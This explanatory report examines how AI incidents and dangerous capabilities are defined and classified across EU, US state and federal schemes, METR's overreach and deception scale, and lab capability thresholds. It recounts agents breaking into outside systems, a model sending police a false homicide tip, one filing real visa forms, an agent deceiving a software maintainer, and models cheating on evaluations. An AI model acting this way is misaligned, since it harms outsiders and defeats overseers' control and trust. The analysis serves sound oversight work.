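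The hospital's overdose would not be a control incident, because the assistant did what staff asked, though badly, and crossed no boundary. The supplier's general-purpose model is a closer case. It broke into a copy of the hospital's network, but it did so in a sealed test and on the testers' instructions. If it had gone on to enter the real network, that would have been a control incident even if it had touched no patient's record.

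The agencies define a control near-miss separately, as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a monitor had blocked the supplier's model on its way to the real network, the event would probably qualify. Such an event comes close to a loss of control but may be far from causing harm, so counting it with ordinary near misses, such as the pharmacist's intercepted overdose, mixes two kinds of event.

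Under the practices, organisations should first make any legally required reports, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and notify the parties whose systems the agent compromised. The practices then encourage them to share information about control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. This gives near-misses a recipient, which they generally lack under the laws, but sharing them is voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the intended readers are organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The Mitiga co-founder who tallied the disclosed cases objects in TechRadar that this leaves out the victims. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating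 an agent at the time. NIST plans further guidance, and MeriTalk reports that it may come in two parts, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse and malfunction.

The White House is developing its own reporting process through the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump set up on 4 October. The process also covers hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards, while the practices do not. Developers were to disclose incidents immediately, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's warning to them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force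 was considering making reports mandatory, and that its recommendations are due 120 days after it began, around the start of February 2027.

The process was still unfinished in mid-November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a meeting on 12 November at which Michael spoke of progress on national standards for reporting. Officials also discussed how companies could come forward without fear of legal consequences, though accounts differ on which companies they meant. CNA names providers of critical infrastructure. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. That would be a marked change from October, when the task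 force threatened AI companies with unspecified consequences.

On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones that include an external auditor by the end of December and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, but no reporting process. For now, a developer that wants to obey the October demand has to choose its own definition of an incident. The agencies' "control incident" is the obvious choice for cases in which the agent acted on its own.

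| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Not covered |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Only some cases of deception |
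| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | The state | Essentially as in California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident | None fixed; voluntary | NIST and the NSA, plus affected parties | Defined separately; voluntary |
| White House task force | Incidents, hacks and jailbreaks | "Immediately"; process unfinished | Federal officials | Undecided |

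### Grading how far an agent went

All of these triggers determine only whether a case qualifies. A response team with twenty control incidents also needs to know which to look at first, and the agencies recommend severity scoring as part of an organisation's preparation. Scales based on injury or financial loss are little help with agents that cross boundaries in tests, because most of those cases would get the lowest score.

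*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. Its scale, designed for such cases, scores each incident separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions). For example, an agent may delete files it was told to keep but report this truthfully, which is only overreach, or it may stay within its permissions but invent test results, which is only deception.

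The overreach and deception scores each have four tiers, which METR bases on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the behaviour. Agents that stayed within the bounds of the task are in the lowest tier. Agents that subverted routine security or monitoring rank higher, and those that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down are in the top tier. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

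METR built the scale for a risk report, and no tier requires anyone to act. It could still work well for triage because the tier indicates which layer of oversight has to work. A team could handle a low-tier incident through ordinary monitoring and send a top-tier one straight to senior staff, because the agent was already resisting the people who would normally deal with it. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if the operators had used it.

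The scale measures how well an agent evaded control, not how much damage it did. The Philadelphia case would probably rank low within its tier for overreach because sending a false tip to the police takes little skill, but a false report of a homicide could have sent armed officers to someone's door. A technically brilliant escape inside a sealed test could rank far above it. A response team would therefore need a second scale for actual and potential harm.

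The choice of grader is another weakness. Seven of the 44 incidents come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, so the model is probably grading some of its own behaviour. The damage is limited because the grader only orders cases within a tier, but a model from another developer could easily check the grades. The agencies recommend this kind of cross-check for the key facts of an incident.

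The sample is not suitable for estimating how often each tier occurs. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, much as SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in such tests. Many public accounts had too little detail to grade the incidents easily, and METR cannot rule out far worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

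### What the schemes share, and what they assume

Despite their different vocabularies, the schemes rely on a small set of questions, which a responder could work through in this order:

```
Did an AI system play a part in the event?
|-- No  -> use ordinary safety or security procedures
`-- Yes, or probably
    |
    Has serious harm happened, or is it imminent?
    |-- Yes -> check the legal deadlines, then continue
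    `-- No, or not known yet -> continue
        |
        Did the system get past a limit set by its operator?
        |-- Yes, uninstructed -> if significant, control incident
        |-- Yes, instructed   -> misuse or cybersecurity incident
        |-- Yes, cause unknown -> contain it and investigate
        `-- No
            |
            Was there a foreseeable risk that it would?
            |-- Yes -> control near-miss
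            `-- No  -> log the case and watch for similar ones
```

The process continues after a "yes" on harm, because an agent that injures someone may also have escaped its operator's control. The EU rules and most of SB 53 depend on the question about harm, while the agencies' practices depend on the questions below it. METR's scale applies once someone has established that the agent acted against the user's intention.

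The schemes make different assumptions about what a responder knows in the first hours. The European definition of a serious incident assumes that the company has heard about the harm and can connect it to the system. A hospital would know both within minutes of an overdose, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not hear of the harm until the best time to act has passed. Article 73 makes this a little easier, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough. California's 24-hour rule goes further, because a developer can judge that people are in danger before anyone is hurt. But the rule only applies to critical safety incidents, and most kinds of those require an injury.

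To identify a control incident, the operator has to know what the agent's limits were and what the agent did, but not whether it caused harm. A developer that follows the agencies' recommendations to write down the intended scope of each task and keep tamper-resistant logs could often establish both within hours. A developer that relied on an unwritten understanding of the task will first have to settle whether there was a limit at all. METR's scale requires the most evidence. Grading deception requires a transcript detailed enough to show what the agent concealed, and grading overreach requires some evidence that the agent knew it was going too far.

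"Uninstructed" is probably the hardest word in these definitions to apply early. To establish that nobody directed an action, an investigator has to check the operator's instructions and then everything the agent read before it acted, since an attacker could have hidden a command in a web page, a file or a message from another agent. Finding such a command nearly settles the question, but failing to find one after two hours of searching proves very little.

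The affected organisation is in a worse position. The Mitiga co-founder notes in TechRadar that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, and the affected company has only its own system logs. Those logs can show which account opened which file, but not whether the agent was acting on someone's instructions. Companies typically keep them for 90 days. In the Australian case, notice came after 84 days, so a victim with that policy would have had less than a week to save the earliest entries. The co-founder sells security services to such companies, but that doesn't change this calculation.

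Mistakes by the operator can also make an incident hard to classify. Some of Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The models may have done as instructed, in which case the people running the test made the error. Or the models may have broken an implicit policy against touching real systems, and the definition also covers breaches of implicit policies. Deciding between these readings requires studying what the models had reason to believe, which takes much longer than a night shift.

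A responder can often act before anyone knows whether someone instructed the agent. The practices recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures and tampering with monitors, and none of these conditions depends on who gave the instruction. In each case the operator stops the affected agents, pauses similar ones, revokes the credentials they obtained and preserves the evidence. The cause matters more afterwards, when the developer decides whether to retrain the model or to protect it better against hostile text. For the first report, it would be safer to use "the agent got past a limit" as the trigger and allow "unknown" as an answer to whether anyone instructed it. Otherwise a company could hold back a report for weeks while it investigates whether there was an attacker.

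## How are dangerous capabilities classified?

Developers also use capability thresholds to triage models before anything goes wrong. A threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, and the developer plans stronger safeguards, tighter security or limits on release for any model that crosses it.

### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. In OpenAI's summary, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also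 requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a regulated or new biological threat by operating laboratory equipment without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

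OpenAI uses both automated tests and human judgment to classify a model's capabilities. It decides in advance which test scores count as warning signs, and a group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI's senior leadership then approves or rejects the safeguards the group recommends.

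Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain these weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model meets CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment. For CB-1, Anthropic plans filters on what the model will discuss, checks on who gets exemptions, and security controls. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and to warn policymakers about the most worrying threats.

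Anthropic's capability thresholds used to be more binding. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy paired each capability level with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 to stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Its thresholds therefore serve more to warn of danger than to stop development, although Anthropic (2026) notes that it can still pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

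Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the levels for misuse cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Other levels cover accelerating and automating AI research. DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

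### Why the same word means different things

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in creating them | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training in making or obtaining them and deploying them | CBRN uplift level 1: enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
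| New chemical or biological weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop one; also includes making a known biological threat without human intervention | CB-2: replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | No separate threshold | Cyber uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
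| AI research | High: like a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | One threshold: replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Acceleration level 1: progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation level 1: replaces any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
| What "critical" means | The higher of two levels | Not the name of a level | Every level |

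A model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen would probably be rated High at OpenAI, meet CB-1 at Anthropic and reach a critical capability level at DeepMind. Someone comparing only the labels might think DeepMind's described the most dangerous model. California uses "critical" differently, in the term "critical safety incident", which describes an event.

Companies would also disagree on how to classify some models. Suppose a model could run a laboratory by itself and produce a regulated pathogen that scientists have known for decades. OpenAI would classify the model as Critical because no human intervened, but the model would not meet CB-2 because the pathogen isn't new.

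The companies also measure from different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological threats to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares a model's help with novel weapons to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixing the year is sensible because a model would otherwise seem less dangerous once competing models matched it. But the same model adds less to the tools of 2023 than to those of 2021, so the thresholds would differ slightly even if they were worded identically.

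The companies' thresholds differ most in degree for AI research. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold growth. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months. Sustained for a full year on the same baseline, that speed-up would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures progress by generations of models, but a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's.

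Definitions also change within a company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to both the novel-weapons (CB-2) and the AI research thresholds since the previous report. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording for novel weapons concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic considers the change a clarification. Even so, a claim that a model "does not meet CB-2" is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the policy it refers to.

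Anthropic's AI research threshold is unusual because it can depend on the pace of a whole company's progress rather than on any single model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a researcher who recorded only "Anthropic: AI research threshold crossed, November 2026" would probably attribute the capability to a model that, in Anthropic's judgement, doesn't have it.

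In August, Anthropic put its acceleration below this threshold, at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, Zinner writes. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A company deciding on safeguards needs a fixed threshold, but a researcher would learn more from the estimate and its uncertainty.

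### Acting on "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as expert assessments and preliminary test results from the previous few days. Before deciding which level Astra was at, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments further and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

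"Cannot rule out" is a triage label for cases where the evidence is too weak for a firm classification but strong enough that waiting would be dangerous. Hospitals handle chest pain the same way before the blood tests come back. OpenAI's framework already allowed for such cases. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on the safeguards without waiting for a formal decision.

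OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, under these precautions, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still paused on 18 August, and monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitored. The Hugging Face attack had prompted some of the same measures, so the label was not responsible for all of the paused work and extra computing.

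By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a public test that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra clearly outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that test. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how well Astra's success against these two would carry over to others.

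On the simplest reading of its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still promising the update. It nevertheless continued some development of Astra under stricter controls, and in September it judged its new safeguards good enough for release. That decision may have been reasonable, but nobody could have predicted it from the word "Critical" and the published rules alone.

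Who gets access to a model depends on how it behaves and how well its safeguards work, as well as its level. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to vetted security customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

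For research, "cannot rule out" is a poor category because it describes the tests as much as the model. Careless testing can rule out very little, so a stronger model may get a firmer label than a weaker one if its developer tested it more thoroughly. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted under uncertainty, yet a table of labels would list OpenAI's model as possibly over the threshold and Anthropic's as below it. The label would be more useful if developers stated in advance which results would rule the capability out.

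### Thresholds and research measures

Testers checking whether a model has crossed a threshold want to know the most it could do for a determined attacker. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely refuse, at their highest settings and with the best tools available, and still treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Researchers comparing models need to give each one the same tools, time and number of attempts. A model that succeeds after a month of work by experts may have crossed a threshold, but that success can't be compared fairly with another model's first try.

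The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had models attempt a simulated attack on a computer network. One model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. For triage, the main question is whether a model can complete the attack under those conditions, and one genuine success shows that it can. That success still counts when other attempts fail, because a real attacker can also try again.

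The results are much weaker evidence about which model is better. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the exact method sets the lower end at the true rate where 3 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end at the rate where 3 or fewer would. This interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and the interval for 6 in 10 runs from about 26% to 88%.

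The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, so both models could have a true success rate of 50%. This overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the true rates really were 30% and 60%, testers would need roughly 40 attempts per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

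Running more attempts does not resolve disagreement about what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported three values for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in some runs: 11.3 hours counting those runs as failures, 71 hours leaving them out, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes.

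The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's March 2026 correction changed recent models' values by up to 20%. METR did not consider the June figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A chart showing only one of the three values could make progress look slow or fast, depending on a rule most readers would never see.

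The best way to handle cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should probably count cheating as failure. Someone assessing danger should read the cheating runs separately, because a model may need considerable skill to get around a test. Discarding those runs would remove some of the evidence that a safety team most needs, while counting them as ordinary successes would credit the model with solving tasks that it avoided. Labeling cheating runs separately lets both groups use the same data.

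### What incidents reveal about capabilities

An incident can show that a capability exists, much as a successful test can. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they demonstrated that they could compromise a real company's systems. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment) alone to contain its most capable models. It now trains those models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, so that it can find weaknesses before they lead to another incident.

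The evidence applies to the system as it ran at the time, including its tools and safeguards. Astra took no part in the attack, so the attack is no evidence of what Astra could do. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. An incident report is therefore much more useful for classifying capabilities if it records the model's version, its tools and which safeguards were active.

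Incidents are weaker evidence of a model's capability when a person did part of the work. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on how much a model adds to what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. If the police find that a suspect in a ricin plot consulted a chatbot, they have evidence of misuse, but he might have found the same information in a library. To classify the capability, testers would still have to compare what people can do with and without the model.

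A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose testers think it equally likely that a model can or cannot break into a well-defended bank. If it can, they put the chance that someone will use it that way within a year, and that anyone will notice, at 5%. After a year without an incident, the probability that the model has the capability falls only from 50% to about 49%:

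0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

One confirmed break-in by the model without human help would raise it to nearly 100%. The quiet year would be more informative to the testers if many people had tried to misuse the model and reliable monitoring had shown that they all failed.

A model may also have a capability and rarely use it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which models faced very hard tasks and could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests in one simulated setting, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra. But Astra was the better attacker, so ranking the models' capabilities by how often they attempted a break-in would have put them in the wrong order.

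For the gravest capabilities, there may be no incidents to learn from. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with earlier tools. Under its framework, a developer may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. A researcher who finds no such cases in the AI Incident Database learns little, because it was already likely that none had been reported.

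## What makes a category definition usable?

Capability thresholds and incident definitions share the weakness that someone has to decide what "many", "serious" or "significant" means in a particular case. An operational definition makes this easier by stating which observations put a case in a category. Two coders who have never met should usually choose the same label when they apply the definition to the same evidence.

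### What a definition has to fix

A usable category definition should start with conditions that coders can check separately. With CSET's four elements of AI harm, for example, a coder who rejects a case can point to the missing element, such as a link between the injury and the system. "Loss of control" has no separate conditions to check, so coders who disagree about whether a case qualifies have little way to settle the disagreement.

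Exclusions remove cases that meet the conditions but belong somewhere else. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) excludes an agent's actions from its definition of "control incident" if an attacker directed them. The Mitiga co-founder complains in TechRadar that this creates a blind spot for the companies such an agent harms. Those companies can still treat the event as a cybersecurity incident, but a codebook should state this, because otherwise an excluded case may end up in no category.

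The standard of evidence determines how sure a coder has to be. The AI Incident Database sets a low standard by accepting "alleged" harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that most decisions about what to include depend on whether someone alleges that a case meets the criteria. Editors can therefore act without waiting years for a court ruling, but they also record some allegations that turn out to be false.

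A definition also needs a unit of counting. If the invented hospital's assistant recommends the wrong dose for one patient three times in a night, a coder without such a unit could reasonably record one incident or three.

Some facts will always be missing, even where the law requires reports. Paeth and colleagues note that logs may never have recorded the relevant details, or may have been destroyed. Coders therefore need an "unknown" option, as in the Agent Incident Registry, and a rule for when to give up. For estimates that rest on expert opinion, Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

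Finally, coders need examples of what a category includes and what it excludes. McGregor and colleagues list three headlines that are not incidents. One reports that China has developed an AI "prosecutor", which has not yet caused harm. Another is a warning that deepfakes threaten online relationships, with no specific example. The third reports that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software, a flaw nobody has exploited. The database records such reports separately as "issues". McGregor and colleagues explain why each headline is excluded, so coders can apply the same reasons to other headlines.

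### Rewriting "serious loss of control"

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported more than 300 real-world incidents in July. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, these were cases in which AI systems escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. A chatbot that ignores a request for a shorter answer and an agent that breaks into a company could both fit that description. An agency that wants its staff to record only "serious loss of control" would need a definition that separates the two.

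The first step is to separate "loss of control" from "serious". Whether an incident is a loss of control depends on what the agent did and what its operator allowed, not on how much it matters. A coder should judge the two separately, because an agent can cross a clear limit and do no damage.

Next, "control" has to be defined by something a coder can observe, such as a limit the operator set before the event. Written rules and technical restrictions are easy to check. Implicit limits are harder, but the task itself often supplies one. Hoefer describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The model crossed a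 limit even if no written rule barred it from using the real site, because the task specified a practice copy.

"Loss" should mean that the forbidden action took effect before anyone stopped it. If a monitor had blocked the form before it was sent, the case would be a near miss.

A definition of "serious" needs a list of observable signs. A first draft might list three: the agent entered an outsider's systems without permission, it kept going after an order to stop or disabled its monitoring, or somebody died or needed medical treatment. The agency should test this draft on a difficult case. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to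 accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The draft would classify this as a loss of control, but not a serious one.

That seems wrong, because the agent deceived a real person to do damage. The agency could add a fourth sign, that a person outside the operator's organisation had to deal with a false claim by the agent. This would also cover the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The visa applications are borderline, but they would not count if no official had to judge their contents.

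| Element | Rule for "serious loss of control" |
|---|---|
| Conditions | An AI agent took an action that crossed a limit its operator had set, in writing, by technical means or through the task itself. The action took effect before anyone stopped it. |
| Signs that it was serious (at least one) | Unauthorised entry to an outsider's systems; continuing after an order to stop, or disabling monitoring; a false claim that an outsider had to deal with; death or an injury that needed treatment. |
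| Exclusions | If the operator or an attacker directed the action, record it as misuse or a cybersecurity incident. If it happened in a sealed test designed to provoke it, record a test result. |
| Evidence | A log, a transcript, or a statement by the operator or the affected party. If only the press reports it, add "alleged". |
| Unit | One incident for each operator and task, from the first crossing until the agents stop. Record runs, actions and affected organisations separately. |
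| Missing facts | Enter "unknown", never "no". Mark the label provisional and review it after 30 days. |
| Inside the category | The Hugging Face break-in; the attempt to deceive the software maintainer. |
| Outside the category | The visa applications (loss of control, but not serious); a break-in that a monitor blocked (near miss); the hospital overdose (no limit crossed). |

Reasonable people could still reject this definition. Someone may think, for example, that 20 submissions to a live government site are serious whatever happened to them. But that person can now propose a fifth sign and see which other cases it would also include.

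### Three cases under six schemes

The visa applications show how much depends on a single word. Two other cases, the Hugging Face break-in and a dispute over hiring software, help to compare the existing schemes. The hiring dispute is a typical example rather than a specific case. Rejected applicants allege that an employer's screening software marked down older people for several years, and no court has ruled yet.

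The codings in the table are the author's reading of the definitions and the public accounts, not official decisions.

| Scheme | Visa applications | Hugging Face break-in | Hiring software | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | No; a hazard at most | Probably, as harm to property | Yes, if the allegation is true | "leads to"; for Hugging Face, "property" |
| EU, serious incident | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the allegation is true and EU law applies | "leads to"; for Hugging Face, "serious"; for hiring, "infringement" |
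| California, critical safety incident | No | No | No | "death or bodily injury"; for hiring, also "frontier model" |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, control incident | Probably | Yes | No | "uninstructed"; for the visa forms, "significant" |
| CSET harm categories | No harm | Tangible, if there was damage or loss | Intangible (unequal treatment), once there is evidence | "observable"; for hiring, "protected characteristic" |
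| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; intent unclear; before deployment | AI; intent unclear; before deployment | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment | "expected"; for hiring, "main cause" |

California's definition covers none of the three cases. The EU's covers the hiring case and perhaps the Hugging Face break-in. The OECD's and the US agencies' definitions probably cover two cases each, but not the same two. Two countries could therefore publish the same total even though the break-in is the only case they both counted.

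The visa applications don't meet any definition that requires harm. Whether they were a control incident depends on how "significant" is read. Anthropic said that cases of this kind had "minimal real-world impact", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The White House described the group of incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. In the agencies' definition, "significant" describes the agent's action, not its effects, so a small impact doesn't rule out a control incident. Submitting forms to a live government site 20 times, when the task was to practise, is probably significant enough.

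For the break-in to qualify, the OECD definition requires harm to property, while the EU definition requires *serious* harm to property. Neither phrase alone settles whether a break-in harms property if the owner keeps everything and only has to investigate and repair. Adding an example that qualifies and one that doesn't would help more than adding another adjective like "serious".

The EU definition is also uneven because it requires harm to health or property to be serious but sets no such threshold for breaches of fundamental-rights law. Under a literal reading, one proven case of unlawful discrimination could qualify, while a break-in at a major AI platform might not. Lawmakers may have intended this, since a breach of fundamental rights is grave in itself, but the word "serious" in the category's name does not describe every case it covers.

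Classifying the hiring case depends mostly on how much evidence of harm is required. The AI Incident Database could list it as soon as someone alleged harm. A coder who applies the OECD definition has to decide whether an allegation, a settlement or a judgment is enough, and that decision could change the date on which the case qualifies by years. Paeth and colleagues note that the system may also change during a long-running incident. For example, the software used in the first year may have discriminated while its replacement did not.

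The victims may also be impossible to identify. Suppose the software passes 30% of younger applicants but only 20% of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. At the younger group's rate, 300 older applicants would have passed instead of 200, but nobody can tell who the additional 100 would have been. A definition that requires an identifiable victim may exclude this case, even though the evidence of harm to the group is strong. CSET avoids this problem for intangible harm by requiring only that the group can be described.

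MIT's intent field depends on whether the outcome was "expected". The model presumably expected to submit a visa form, but Anthropic did not expect a submission to the real site. One coder could choose "intentional" because the model acted to complete its task, and another "unintentional" because Anthropic never wanted the form submitted there. A codebook could fix this in one line by stating whose expectation counts.

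### What counts as one incident?

Developers choose their own units for counting incidents, and the choice affects the total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts one incident for each organisation whose systems a model entered. TechRadar's list of victims includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that all installed the same malicious package, which would be one incident if counted by cause and 15 if counted by affected system.

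The cut-off for inclusion matters just as much. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents again. That count covers only known cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems during these evaluations. The visa applications later showed that models had also done things they shouldn't have that fell outside this definition.

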